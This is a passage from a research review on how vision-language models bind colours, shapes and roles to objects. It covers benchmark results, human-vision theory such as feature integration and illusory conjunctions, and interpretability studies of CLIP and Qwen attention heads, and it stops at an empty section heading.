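The first four abilities cover about 5% of the benchmark. Actions and interactions come closest to testing roles, and Qwen-3.8-Max's lead over GPT-6 Astra there comes from three questions. Line tracing tests a different kind of relation, namely which two ends a line connects when it crosses others. Charts may also require binding, such as matching a bar to its label, but their scores don't separate this from reading.

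Relative orientation has enough questions to support a comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on PerceptionBench's relation questions, scored only 23.1% on it. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score but still failed almost half the questions. Performance on relations evidently depends on which relations a test contains, and changes of viewpoint seem to be much harder than the relations most common in PerceptionBench.

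These figures may overstate the accuracy of an agent that clicks after its first reading, because Su and colleagues gave each model three attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-6 Astra scored 56.5% this way. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 18.8%, if one attempt in three succeeded on every solved question, to 56.5%, if all three did.

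Su and colleagues describe in detail four failures with varied causes, none of which requires a model to have swapped two objects. All four models they examined read the misspelt word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", a reading error driven by expectation. Asked how many rings matched the colour of a marked one, the models gave totals from 16 to 171 when the answer was 106. The models also missed a panda hidden in a pattern of stripes, and reported that a fox was looking at the observer when its head faced forward but its eyes turned left.

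Su and colleagues also give an example from outside their benchmark that matters more for agents. A model correctly answered that three mobile phone stations in a table met certain conditions, but the position it gave as evidence missed the relevant cell. This output would pass a test that grades only the answer. But a computer-use agent acts on the position, so it could click in the wrong place.

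### Relations in Blind-Spots-Bench

*Blind-Spots-Bench* contains even less about relations. In October 2025, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students for problems that seemed easy but that the leading chatbots got wrong, and they built the benchmark's 235 questions from the responses. Spatial reasoning is the most common label, with 53 questions. But only 43 of the 235 questions ask a model to answer in text about an image. The rest are text puzzles or requests to draw something, so at least ten of the spatial questions, and probably most, do not test how a model reads a picture.

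No model got more than 57.1% of the 21 counting questions right, and the best score on the six questions about attributes and patterns was 41.7%. Across all 43 image questions, Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 66.9% and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.7%. These scores are averages over four attempts, which are closer to what an agent would achieve than the share of questions a model gets right at least once. Gemini-3-flash averaged 64.5% but was right at least once on 83.7% of the questions.

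### What the strongest models now do well

All three benchmarks favour questions that models get wrong, so their scores underestimate performance on ordinary scenes. Tasks that weren't selected this way measure that performance better. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an agent draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs and is scored on whether the right rooms connect. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as humans, on a scale where 0 is a random plan and 1 is a perfect one. The strongest models can therefore recover this kind of spatial relation about as well as people when they have many views and time to combine them, though both fall well short of a perfect plan.

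Models have also improved quickly at interpreting single photographs. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra identified assembly mistakes in IKEA furniture about 80% of the time, compared with 28% for the best model of November 2025. Finding a mistake such as a bracket that faces the wrong way requires comparing how the parts fit together with how they should.

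These results and GPT-4.1's 91% score on swapped colours make it implausible that models have a general inability to bind. The strongest models reliably connect colours to objects in simple scenes and usually work out how visible parts are arranged. But an 80% success rate still means one error in five, which is a lot for an agent that acts without checking.

Models still struggle to recognise unexpected roles, although the evidence is informal. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026) describes a game in which nine models drew pictures in code and other models guessed what they showed. Scores on ordinary words ranged from 70 to 87 points, but no model exceeded 34 on prompts that contradict common sense. Most guesses for "a mouse chasing a cat" were wrong, and no model recognised a cat cleaning up a person's droppings. Some of the drawings may have shown the usual roles or left it unclear who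 was chasing. Testing with photographs or careful drawings of both the usual and reversed roles would remove that doubt.

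## What research on human vision suggests about the cause

People make binding errors too. Someone who briefly sees a green square and a red circle while busy with another task may report a red square. Psychologists have studied these errors, called illusory conjunctions, since the 1970s. The best-known explanation, feature integration theory, is now also a candidate explanation for binding errors in vision-language models.

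### Feature integration theory

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people perceive features first and objects only afterwards. Their account has four steps:

1. Vision registers simple features, such as colours, orientations and directions of movement, across the whole scene at once. This needs no attention.
2. Attention selects one location.
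3. Attention joins the features at that location into a single object, such as a red vertical line.
4. Attention moves to another location and joins the features there.

After step 1, a person has roughly the information that a feature code contains. Red, blue, square and circle are all present, but the colors are not paired with the shapes. The remaining steps are serial attention, which means processing objects one at a time.

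Treisman's *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* explains how location links an object's features. Separate maps for colour, orientation and other properties connect to a master map of locations. When attention selects a place on the master map, it retrieves whatever each feature map holds for that place.

According to the theory, vision still combines features outside attention, so people do not see loose colours without shapes. However, these combinations depend on expectation or chance. Expectation is often good enough, and Treisman and Gelade note that people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Expectation does not help with two invoices or two bottles, where either pairing of features is plausible.

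### Search times

If the theory is right, a target with a unique feature should stand out however many distractors surround it, but a target identifiable only by a combination of features should take longer to find as the number of distractors grows.

Treisman and Gelade asked six people to find a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Every distractor shared either the target's shape or its colour, so people could not identify the target by one feature alone. For comparison, the same people looked for any blue letter or any S among the same distractors. The displays held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters. The table shows how many milliseconds each additional letter added to the search.

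| Target | Target present | Target absent |
|---|---|---|
| Green T (a conjunction) | 28.7 | 67.1 |
| Blue letter or S (a single feature) | 3.1 | 25.1 |

People needed about 1.26 seconds to find the green T among 30 letters and 0.54 seconds to find the blue letter or the S, according to lines fitted to the search times. The times for the green T were also consistent with people checking the letters one by one. Someone who stops at the target will check about half the letters on average if it is present and all of them if it is absent. Each extra letter should therefore add about half as much time when the target is present as when it is absent, and it actually added 43% as much.

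When the green T was the only letter in the display, people responded to it as fast as they did to a lone blue letter or S, so it was not a hard target in itself. Difficulty alone does not produce the pattern either. In another experiment, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones. They were slower on average than with the coloured letters, but their times did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses.

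Later work weakened the conclusion that finding a conjunction always requires checking every item. Treisman confirmed that people find some conjunctions, such as colour with size, very quickly when the features are easy to tell apart. They may do this by rejecting a whole group of items at once. For example, if a person looking for a green item that moves up and down can ignore everything that moves left and right, any green item left must be the target. Treisman also found that people seem to scan conjunction displays group by group when items with the same features are placed together.

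Practice may also make combinations of features easier to find. Treisman and Gelade had two people search for the green T through 13 blocks of trials, and their times still rose with every added letter. But Tse and colleagues reported at the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century* (2026) that practice can flatten this rise until the target almost pops out. The improvement carried over to new locations and sizes, and even to other combinations. A learned detector for green Ts would not help with these, so people seem to learn something more general.

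Search time may rise because signals are unreliable rather than because attention is serial, according to *The Lower Visual Search Efficiency for Conjunctions Is Due to Noise*. Suppose a person judges all the letters at once, but with small errors. Each added letter is another chance for a brown T to look green or a green X to look like a T, and a conjunction requires both judgements for every letter. Performance would then get worse with more letters, even if the person never checked them one by one. The same objection to inferring serial attention applies to models, whose accuracy can also fall for this reason as the number of objects grows.

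### Illusory conjunctions

Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested the prediction that people will see false combinations of features, called illusory conjunctions, if they can't attend to each object. They showed coloured letters between two black digits for about 200 milliseconds. Participants had to report the digits first, then any letters they had seen and the colours of those letters. Treisman says that participants reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as correct combinations.

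*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes another experiment from the same study. Four coloured shapes appeared between the digits, and a cue then marked where one of the shapes had been. Participants reported features of the other three shapes more often than features that were not in the display. This difference disappeared in a version without the digit task.

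Some of these errors must be guesses, but researchers can estimate how many. In Henderson and McClelland's own experiments, a display had two letters in two of four possible colours. Someone who guesses will name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time, so guessing should produce half as many other-letter errors as absent-colour errors. If a participant named the other letter's colour on 12% of trials and an absent colour on 10%, guessing would explain about 5 of the 12 percentage points, and illusory conjunctions would explain the other 7.

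Guessing also fails to explain a result in *The eye that binds* (2019). Participants made more conjunction errors on the left-hand letter, although they usually reported it first and more accurately. If these errors were guesses, they should have been more common for the letter that people saw less well.

A participant can also answer wrongly by describing the wrong shape. If the cue marks a large blue triangle and the participant describes the small red circle beside it, the participant has bound every feature correctly but made an error of location. Treisman's experiments with dollar signs show that such errors cannot explain every wrong answer. People looking for a dollar sign among S shapes and diagonal lines often reported one when the display contained none, so they could not have picked one from the wrong place. They did so far less often when the display held only S shapes or only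 lines. *InstaBind-Lite* has no such control. A model that answers "blue" for the leftmost car may have attached blue to the wrong car or described the middle one.

Memory is another possible cause, since people might see the right pairing but forget it while they report the digits. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that Treisman and Schmidt's conditions differed not only in attention but also in how long the display lasted, how certain participants were of the target's location and how soon they could report it. When Henderson and McClelland had participants report the letter first, the illusory conjunctions disappeared, but that order may have made the digits seem less important. The researchers then kept the digits as the priority and revealed the order of reporting only after the display. Illusory conjunctions became rarer but still occurred, so memory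 can't explain all of them.

Henderson and McClelland raise the most damaging objection to the theory. They argue that most published illusory conjunctions involve closely spaced objects and result from crowding, in which neighbouring objects interfere with each other's perception, especially away from the centre of gaze. These errors occur even when people have plenty of viewing time and no second task, and they disappear when the objects are farther apart. If models have a similar weakness, it could explain why the traceable errors in *InstaBind-Lite* matched an adjacent object more often than expected by chance, without any role for attention.

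Illusory conjunctions between distant objects occur only with a brief display and a competing task. Even these errors did not fit the theory well in Henderson and McClelland's experiments. The theory implies that both letters should lie within the attended area, but the position of the letter that supplied the wrong colour made no difference. Errors increased when the target letter was just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. The researchers conclude that people can normally bind a few objects at once but lose this ability when overloaded.

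*Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) also attributes binding errors to overload, but traces the overload to the complexity of the whole task. Researchers in this field adjust the display time until the task is neither trivial nor hopeless, and at that difficulty, reporting a feature with the wrong object is one of the most obvious mistakes to make. Illusory conjunctions are therefore probably real misperceptions in many cases, but they are weak evidence that people always need attention to bind features to objects.

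### Balint's syndrome

Brain damage can cause binding errors even when displays aren't brief. People with Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to the parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, typically see only one object at a time. The best-known patient in this research, R.M., developed it after two strokes. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* describes a test in which he looked at a red X and a yellow O and reported a yellow X. In tests of this kind, he made such errors on 23% of trials, even with up to ten seconds to look.

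*The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception* (Treccani, 2018) reports that R.M. could not say where an object was even when he stared at it. He could still search for a single feature fairly well but had great difficulty searching for conjunctions of features. Feature integration theory predicts this pattern for someone who has the feature maps but can't use the map of locations.

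*Attention and Feature Integration* (Cohen and Rafal, 1991) describes another patient, who had parietal damage on only one side. When a digit task held her attention at the centre of the display, she made many more illusory conjunctions on the side opposite the damage than on the other side. Without the digit task, she made far fewer of these errors on the affected side. Because the comparison is within one person, it ties the errors to attention more closely than R.M.'s case does.

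But these patients also show that some binding occurs without attention. Treccani reports that words and pictures can influence patients who are unaware of them, and to recognise a word, the brain must first join the lines of each letter correctly. Later versions of the theory therefore allow for early, automatic binding, with attention selecting or confirming the results. Attention seems to matter most for arbitrary combinations of different kinds of feature, such as a colour with a shape. That would include most of the bindings that matter on a screen, since any invoice can be due and any button can be disabled.

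Henderson and McClelland question even the evidence from R.M.'s case. In earlier work, they simulated a visual system that processes a few objects in parallel, and the simulation could reproduce the effects of Balint's syndrome. So although the syndrome shows that binding depends on knowing where things are, it doesn't prove that healthy people bind one object at a time.

### Judging relations

Attention also seems to move between objects when people judge how they are arranged. In *Flexible visual processing of spatial relationships* (2012), Franconeri, Scimeca and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people judged the relation between two objects. The signal showed attention shifting during the judgement, even though people feel that they take in both objects at once. The shift could help to assign each object its role, since if attention moves right from the cup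 to the plate, the cup must be on the left. The recording doesn't show that the judgement requires the shift.

*A world unglued*, a review of patients who see one object at a time, notes that R.M. was also greatly impaired at reporting where one item was relative to another. The damage that disrupted his pairing of colours and shapes thus also disrupted his perception of spatial relations. This fits the results for models on *PerceptionBench*, where relations were about as hard as attributes.

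### How neurons could mark what belongs together

Feature integration theory describes what attention does but not how neurons represent the result. Christoph von der Malsburg developed one proposal, which is that neurons representing features of the same object fire in synchrony. If a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, the neurons that respond to red and those that respond to square would fire together, and the neurons for blue and circle would fire together at other moments. In principle, the brain could keep several objects apart at once by giving each its own timing.

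In *Solving the binding problem* (2023), Roelfsema argues that the neurons representing one object's features are bound by all firing more strongly, and that they don't need to oscillate or synchronise. A higher firing rate can mark only one group clearly at a time, because two groups with raised rates would look like one. This account fits serial attention well, while synchrony leaves more room for parallel binding.

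Brain recordings have not settled how the brain binds features. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium, Chica and colleagues compared trials on which people combined colour and shape correctly with trials on which they did not. On correct trials, coupling between visual, parietal and frontal areas was stronger, and the slow alpha and beta rhythms had more power. But the researchers link these rhythms to preparation, suppression of distractors or the reliability of visual information, any of which could improve binding without marking which features belong together.

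### Why reusable features cause interference

Models have neither parietal lobes nor firing rates, so an explanation that covers both people and models has to be more abstract. Frankland, Webb and Cohen offered one in *No Coincidence, George* (2021), which Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, summarise. It has two premises and a conclusion:

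1. A system generalises well if it represents different objects with the same reusable features.
2. Objects that share these features interfere with each other when the system processes them together.
3. The system must therefore give up either the flexibility of reusable features or the speed of parallel processing.

Instead of reusing features, a system could have a dedicated code for each combination. With 15 colours and 15 shapes, it would need 225 codes, compared with 30 reusable features. Adding ten sizes raises the numbers to 2,250 and 40. With reusable features, a system that learns from triangles that red means danger also applies this to red squares. Dedicated codes for "red triangle" and "red square" have no built-in connection that would carry the lesson over.

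The second premise follows from the loss of information in a feature code. Research on human memory gives it some support. *A Probabilistic Palimpsest Model of Visual Short-term Memory* reports that misbinding makes up as much as 30% of errors in some experiments when people have a lot to remember, though other experiments find none. The model reproduces these errors by storing all items in one shared population of units, while models that give each item its own units can't produce them directly.

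The conclusion is less well supported than the premises, because a system could have several copies of the same reusable features and assign one copy to each object. Campbell and colleagues mention such designs, called slot-based models, which have improved visual reasoning without processing objects one at a time. A vision-language model already has something similar, since each visual token can represent red or square independently of the others. Interference becomes likely when one token covers two objects or when attention mixes information between tokens.

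Campbell and colleagues also argue that binding errors suggest models use reusable features, because a model with a dedicated code for each combination of features would have no binding problem. Qwen2.5-VL's internal representations do look compositional in this sense. But errors alone are weak evidence, because low resolution or misread shapes can produce the same wrong answers.

They also warn that training a model on scenes with many objects might reduce errors only by replacing reusable features with dedicated codes, which would harm generalisation. But Tse and colleagues found that what people learned from practising one conjunction helped them with others, which suggests that training might reduce errors without harming generalisation.

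### The test on vision-language models

Campbell and colleagues tested whether models fail in the conditions where, by this argument, interference should occur. They tested five multimodal language models (Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5, LLaVA 1.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4v) and four image generators (Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Google Parti and Google Muse). LLaVA did so badly on search and counting that the researchers left it out of the main results.

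The search task used four sets of 1,000 images. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the images also had a target. In the single-feature condition, models looked for a green circle among red circles, or for a red sphere among green spheres in a three-dimensional version. Every model in the main results was right every time, regardless of the number of distractors. In the conjunction condition, models looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, or for a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew.

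This resembles the human pattern, but the models' single-feature target always differed in colour, whereas Treisman and Gelade also tested targets that differed only in shape. If the models had trouble telling a small L from a small T, they would do worse in the conjunction condition even with perfect binding. A search for an L among Ts of the same colour would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty telling the shapes apart.

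For counting, the language models were shown 1 to 20 objects, and the image generators were told to draw 1 to 10 items of a given food or animal. People counted the items in the drawings. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. The limit is similar in people, who can reliably judge about four to six objects when they have no time to count one by one.

The language models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to greater overlap between the representations of similar objects. That may be right, but misbinding of colour or shape can't explain the errors on identical objects, because if all the objects are red circles, swapping their colours or shapes changes nothing. A model could instead merge two identical objects or lose track of which ones it has already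 counted.

The scene description task comes closest to measuring illusory conjunctions. Models had to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and recombining their features could produce a yellow X that isn't there.

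Errors increased with the number of objects and were most frequent in scenes with the most triplets. The image generators showed the same pattern when they drew scenes from descriptions. However, the score counts every difference between the true and reported lists, including omitted objects and misnamed shades. Scenes with many triplets also tend to repeat colours and shapes, which makes objects easier to merge. Sorting the errors into misbindings, hallucinations and omissions would be a stronger test.

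The page with two invoices has the same structure if the row counts as a feature. Its four buttons form four triplets, such as A's Pay, A's Dispute and B's Dispute. A page with ten invoices has five times as many buttons but 45 times as many triplets (180). If interference works on screens as it seems to in these scenes, long tables that repeat the same buttons in every row should be especially risky.

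The analogy task had 200 trials. In each, a model was given a source pair of shapes and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". The six shapes appeared either together in one image or as pairs in three separate images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one image, then for three.

| Task | GPT-4v | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini Ultra 1.5 |
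|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching pair | 91 → 99 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 56 → 60 |
| Judge whether a pair shares a feature | 80 → 91 | 88 → 98 | 92 → 99 | 84 → 89 |
| Report every colour and shape | 85 → 100 | 97 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Report one colour or shape | 95 → 98 | 86 → 94 | 100 → 100 | 81 → 83 |

Separating the pairs helped wherever a model had room to improve, and GPT-4v's results fit the binding explanation well, but Gemini's do not. Gemini reported every colour and shape correctly from the single image but chose the matching pair only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Its main difficulty was probably with the analogy itself. Separate images may also help in a way unrelated to binding, by giving each shape more visual tokens. Enlarged crops raised accuracy in Yao and colleagues' experiments without removing any ambiguity about which feature belonged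 to which object.

### How far the likeness to hurried vision holds

Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people who have to answer quickly. The models' errors depend on the mix of features as well as the number of objects, as the interference argument predicts. But the researchers did not run the search and counting tasks on people, and they measured accuracy, whereas most human search studies measure response time.

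The models also had more opportunity to examine objects one at a time than a person who sees a display for 200 milliseconds. The prompts for search and counting included an instruction to describe each object before answering, and the image remained available throughout. Either describing the objects doesn't make a model examine them separately, or something other than a lack of serial processing limited its accuracy.

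Models can also reach human accuracy in ways that differ from human vision. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including 23 closed ones, on how they group what they see. Grouping comes before binding, because a system must decide which parts form an object before it can attach features to it. In one task, the models named objects from 80 filled silhouettes that ten people had also seen. The researchers measured whether models and people failed on the same images:

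κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, a model and people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time and people are right 75% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.79 would then give a κ of 0.4.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of these made errors as consistent with people's as people's were with each other's. Claude-Opus-4.6 was the most consistent. The other 30 had a median consistency of 78% of the human level, so their errors overlapped with people's a good deal but not fully.

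The models differed more clearly from people when they counted groups of coloured points. Earlier studies put the human limit for telling such groups apart at roughly 6 to 12 colours, but no family of models showed a matching drop in accuracy. The humanlike limits that Campbell and colleagues found for counting objects may therefore be specific to that task. Neither of these grouping tasks tests which colour belongs to which shape, so the results are stronger evidence against a general likeness to human vision than against the interference argument.

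Brains and some artificial networks also combine features differently. Taylor and Xu reported at the Vision Sciences Society symposium that human visual areas tend to represent colour and form independently, even when one area represents both. In convolutional networks, an older type of image recogniser, colour and form became more entangled from layer to layer. If vision-language models also entangled them, they would have less of the interference that reusable features cause, but more trouble with unfamiliar combinations.

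Feature integration theory is therefore more useful as a source of tests than as a description of how models work. It suggests varying how many features the objects share while keeping the number of objects fixed, and checking each feature separately before attributing an error to binding. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested are now at least two years old, and later ones match colours to objects much better, as GPT-4.1's result on *ColorSwap* shows. Counting has improved less evenly, and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*. These newer tests don't control how many features the objects share, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from interference.

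## How models store and look up which features belong together

When a model says the wrong car is blue, either its internal vectors never carried the right pairing, or they did and the model failed to use it. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers have to read and change those vectors, which they can do only if the model's weights are public. The evidence in this section therefore comes from open models, none with more than about 32 billion parameters.

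### Measuring binding in bits

Huang and colleagues describe a scene by its feature code F and its object code O. Their measure of binding adds a third term, the representation Z, which is whatever set of vectors the model computes from the image. Binding information is the mutual information between O and Z:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O), the entropy of the object code, is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present before anyone reads Z. H(O | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

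Suppose a scene is equally likely to be a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle. H(O) is then 1 bit, and H(F) is 0 because both scenes contain the same four features. Vectors that record only the features carry no binding information. The maximum is 1 bit, which the vectors carry if they fully determine the pairing. If they always make one scene 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so they carry 0.53 bits of binding information. A reader who picks the likelier scene would then be right 90% of the time with only about half of the information.

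In most sets of images the features vary too, and knowing them narrows down the objects. Huang and colleagues subtract this contribution:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The subtraction works because O determines F, so any information Z carries about the features is also information about the objects. If we add two more images to the example, with green in place of blue, and make all four equally likely, H(O) becomes 2 bits, one for whether the second colour is blue or green and one for the pairing. Vectors that record only the features have an I(O; Z) of 1 bit, even though they bind nothing. Subtracting I(F; Z), which is also 1 bit, gives 0. For vectors that also record the pairing, the result is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

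Nobody can calculate H(O | Z) exactly for a real model, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the object code from the model's vectors while the model stays fixed. The probe's average loss can't fall below H(O | Z), so apart from sampling error, the estimate of I(O; Z) can be too low but not too high.

### What the summary token loses

Huang and colleagues applied this to DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. Each test image held 18 coloured shapes, drawn from the 64 possible combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. Each image used six of the colours and six of the shapes. The object code had an entropy of 39.9 bits, of which the features accounted for 7.0.

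| Vectors and probe | Binding information | Share of 39.9 bits | Beyond features | Share of 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear probe | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.3 bits | 0.8% |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 13.9 bits | 42.4% |
| All visual tokens, attention probe | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 31.0 bits | 94.1% |

The linear probe, which can only add up weighted entries of the summary token, recovers almost nothing beyond the features. A probe that also multiplies pairs of entries recovers 44.9% of the binding information, close to the deep network's 48.5%. The summary token therefore holds some pairings, but mostly in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

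The visual tokens hold nearly all of the feature bindings. The attention probe weights the tokens and makes its prediction from their weighted average. When the object it is checking for is in the image, the highest weight almost always falls on that object's patch.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, found the same contrast in SigLIP, the type of encoder that Gemma 3 uses. Their classifiers had to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 distractors, both in the original image and in a copy where the target had swapped colour, shape or both with another object. Using one vector for the whole image, the classifiers got both images right at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. With a learned attention step over the visual tokens, they reached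 93.5%. A version given the positions of the tokens that covered the target reached 99.3%.

Averaging explains much of the loss. If the target covers M of an image's N tokens, changing it moves the average of all tokens only M/N as far as it moves the target's own tokens. For a button that covers one of Gemma 3's 256 image tokens, this fraction is 1/256. Changes elsewhere in the image also move the average. In SigLIP's whole-image vectors, irrelevant changes to the distractors had 7 to 15 times the effect of a change to the target.

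Results on photographs were much weaker. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked pairs of questions about objects of the same kind in one photograph, such as the colours of the upper and lower animals. With the whole-image vectors, both answers were correct about 4% of the time, and the attention step raised this to 17%. Even the version given each object's location reached only 33%. Finding the right tokens therefore helps, but either the colour of a real animal is hard to read from those tokens, or the small classifier was too weak to read it. The tight crops in *InstaBind-Lite* pointed to a similar difficulty with naming colours.

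Most vision-language models pass the visual tokens on to the language model, so in simple scenes the language model starts with nearly all the binding information it needs. Systems that compress an image into one vector, of which CLIP is the best known, do not have this advantage.

### Why CLIP matches captions badly

CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for texts. Training makes an image's vector similar to its caption's vector, so the similarity of the two measures how well they match. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had CLIP choose between an image's correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of synthetic scenes with two objects, it was right 50% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected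 from guessing.

CLIP's image vectors do encode which colour belongs to which object. On the two sets with eight possible colours, a linear probe using only the image vector identified a given object's colour correctly 95% to 96% of the time. That is far above the roughly 50% expected from choosing at random between the two colours present, which is a fairer baseline than the 12% expected from guessing among all eight. In more crowded scenes, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%. Probes on the text vectors did even better, so each half of CLIP stores the pairing, but comparing the image and text vectors doesn't reveal it.

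Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of a vector for each object. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result behaved like the vector of the edited scene. Subtracting both objects' vectors from the image vectors reduced a probe's accuracy at naming the objects from 96% to 1%.

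A sum of this kind preserves the pairing only if each object's vector includes an extra part that depends on which features are combined. If the vector for a red square were just red + square, and likewise for the other objects, both scenes in the example would sum to red + blue + square + circle. Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a scene's features to its vector the binding function, and asked how simple it is.

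CLIP seems to have something closer to a separate entry for each combination of features than a simple rule for building the combinations. Researchers trained networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of the objects' features, then tested them on combinations left out of training. Once the training covered more than 30% of the combinations, probes could read the right features from the predicted vectors over 80% of the time. But for the image encoders, the probes never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time.

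Models can fail to match an image to the right caption because the image encoder and the text encoder each learn their own way to represent which features belong together. Training on unrelated captions does little to align the two. The image and text vectors for "red square" therefore both contain the pairing but encode it differently, and the similarity score compares them without converting one encoding to the other.

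If the two encoders' codes differ in a regular way, translating one into the other should help. Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and trained a single linear map for the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97% on the synthetic scenes, but only from 62% to 74% on the swapped captions for photographs in *SugarCrepe*. A mismatch that one linear map can repair is therefore only part of the problem with the photographs. The study was also not designed to test combinations missing from the training data, where a code with separate entries should do worst.

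CLIP's binding function is not the only possible one. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects, and these learned to recognise new combinations almost perfectly. With 400 possible objects, the training had to include about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. The successful models used a rule close to multiplication. To see why this helps, give red and square the value 1, and blue and circle the value −1:

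| Scene | Add all features | Multiply within each object, then add |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 | (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 |
| Blue square and red circle | −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 | (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2 |

The products differ between the scenes, and a model can calculate them for pairs it has never seen. So in principle, reusable features can support binding in a single vector without a separate entry for every combination. Scenes with two objects test this only mildly, because two objects create little interference.

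### Looking up features by position

A language model that receives the visual tokens still has to pick out the right ones. Assouel and colleagues traced this selection to attention heads in seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

In the simplest task, an image shows an orange triangle and a purple triangle, and the model has to continue the text "There is an orange triangle and a". The layer numbers below are for Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers.

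1. At the words "orange triangle", heads in layers 12 to 16 find the matching visual tokens and retrieve a position index from them. The index represents where the object is, whatever it looks like.
2. At the last word of the text, heads in layers 18 and 19 use this index to work out the index of the object that the text has not yet mentioned.
3. Heads in layers 20 to 27 use the new index as a query. The tokens of the purple triangle have the best-fitting keys, so these heads fetch its features, and the model writes "purple triangle".

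Location thus links an object's features much as it does on the master map in Treisman's theory.

Assouel and colleagues showed that the heads in step 2 pass on an object's place, not its colour. They ran the model on a second image with the two triangles swapped, then copied these heads' output from that run into the run on the first image. The object still to be named was the purple triangle in both images, so copying the output would change nothing if the heads passed on its colour. But if they passed on its place, the model would now fetch whatever stood there in the first image, which was the orange triangle. The copied output pushed the model towards "orange". The heads in step 3 behaved differently. When the second image had a pink triangle where the first had the purple one, copying their output pushed the model towards "pink".

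An earlier version of the work, which covered only Qwen2-VL-7B, includes the most striking test. Assouel and colleagues showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own colour and shape, and asked for the colour of one shape. They then exchanged the position indices of two objects by changing the keys of their visual tokens:

- new keys of A = keys of A + D
- new keys of B = keys of B − D

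D is the average difference between the keys at B's position and those at A's position over many images, so it captures what consistently differs between the two positions and almost nothing about any particular object. With this change in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of positions. The same change in earlier layers had far less effect, which fits the account because the heads that fetch features are in the later layers.

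The final version extends the result to photorealistic images of two coloured animals. Changing the index steered the answer in more than 79% of cases for all seven models and all three groups of heads. These results are the best found in a search over the strength of the change and the number of heads, so a typical setting would do worse.

Models also seem to use the same heads for other tasks. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, disabling the 250 heads (of 2,560) most involved in the three steps reduced accuracy at counting coloured shapes to zero, while disabling the 500 least involved left accuracy close to 70%. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because disabling 250 important heads could damage much more than binding.

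If the model follows the same steps on the page with two invoices, an error at any step could cause a wrong click. The model could retrieve the wrong index for "the paid one", select the position above it instead of below it, or read the label from the wrong button. The experiments used shapes, animals and everyday photographs, so they don't show how well the indices work on a screen with dozens of small controls.

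### How shared features spoil the lookup

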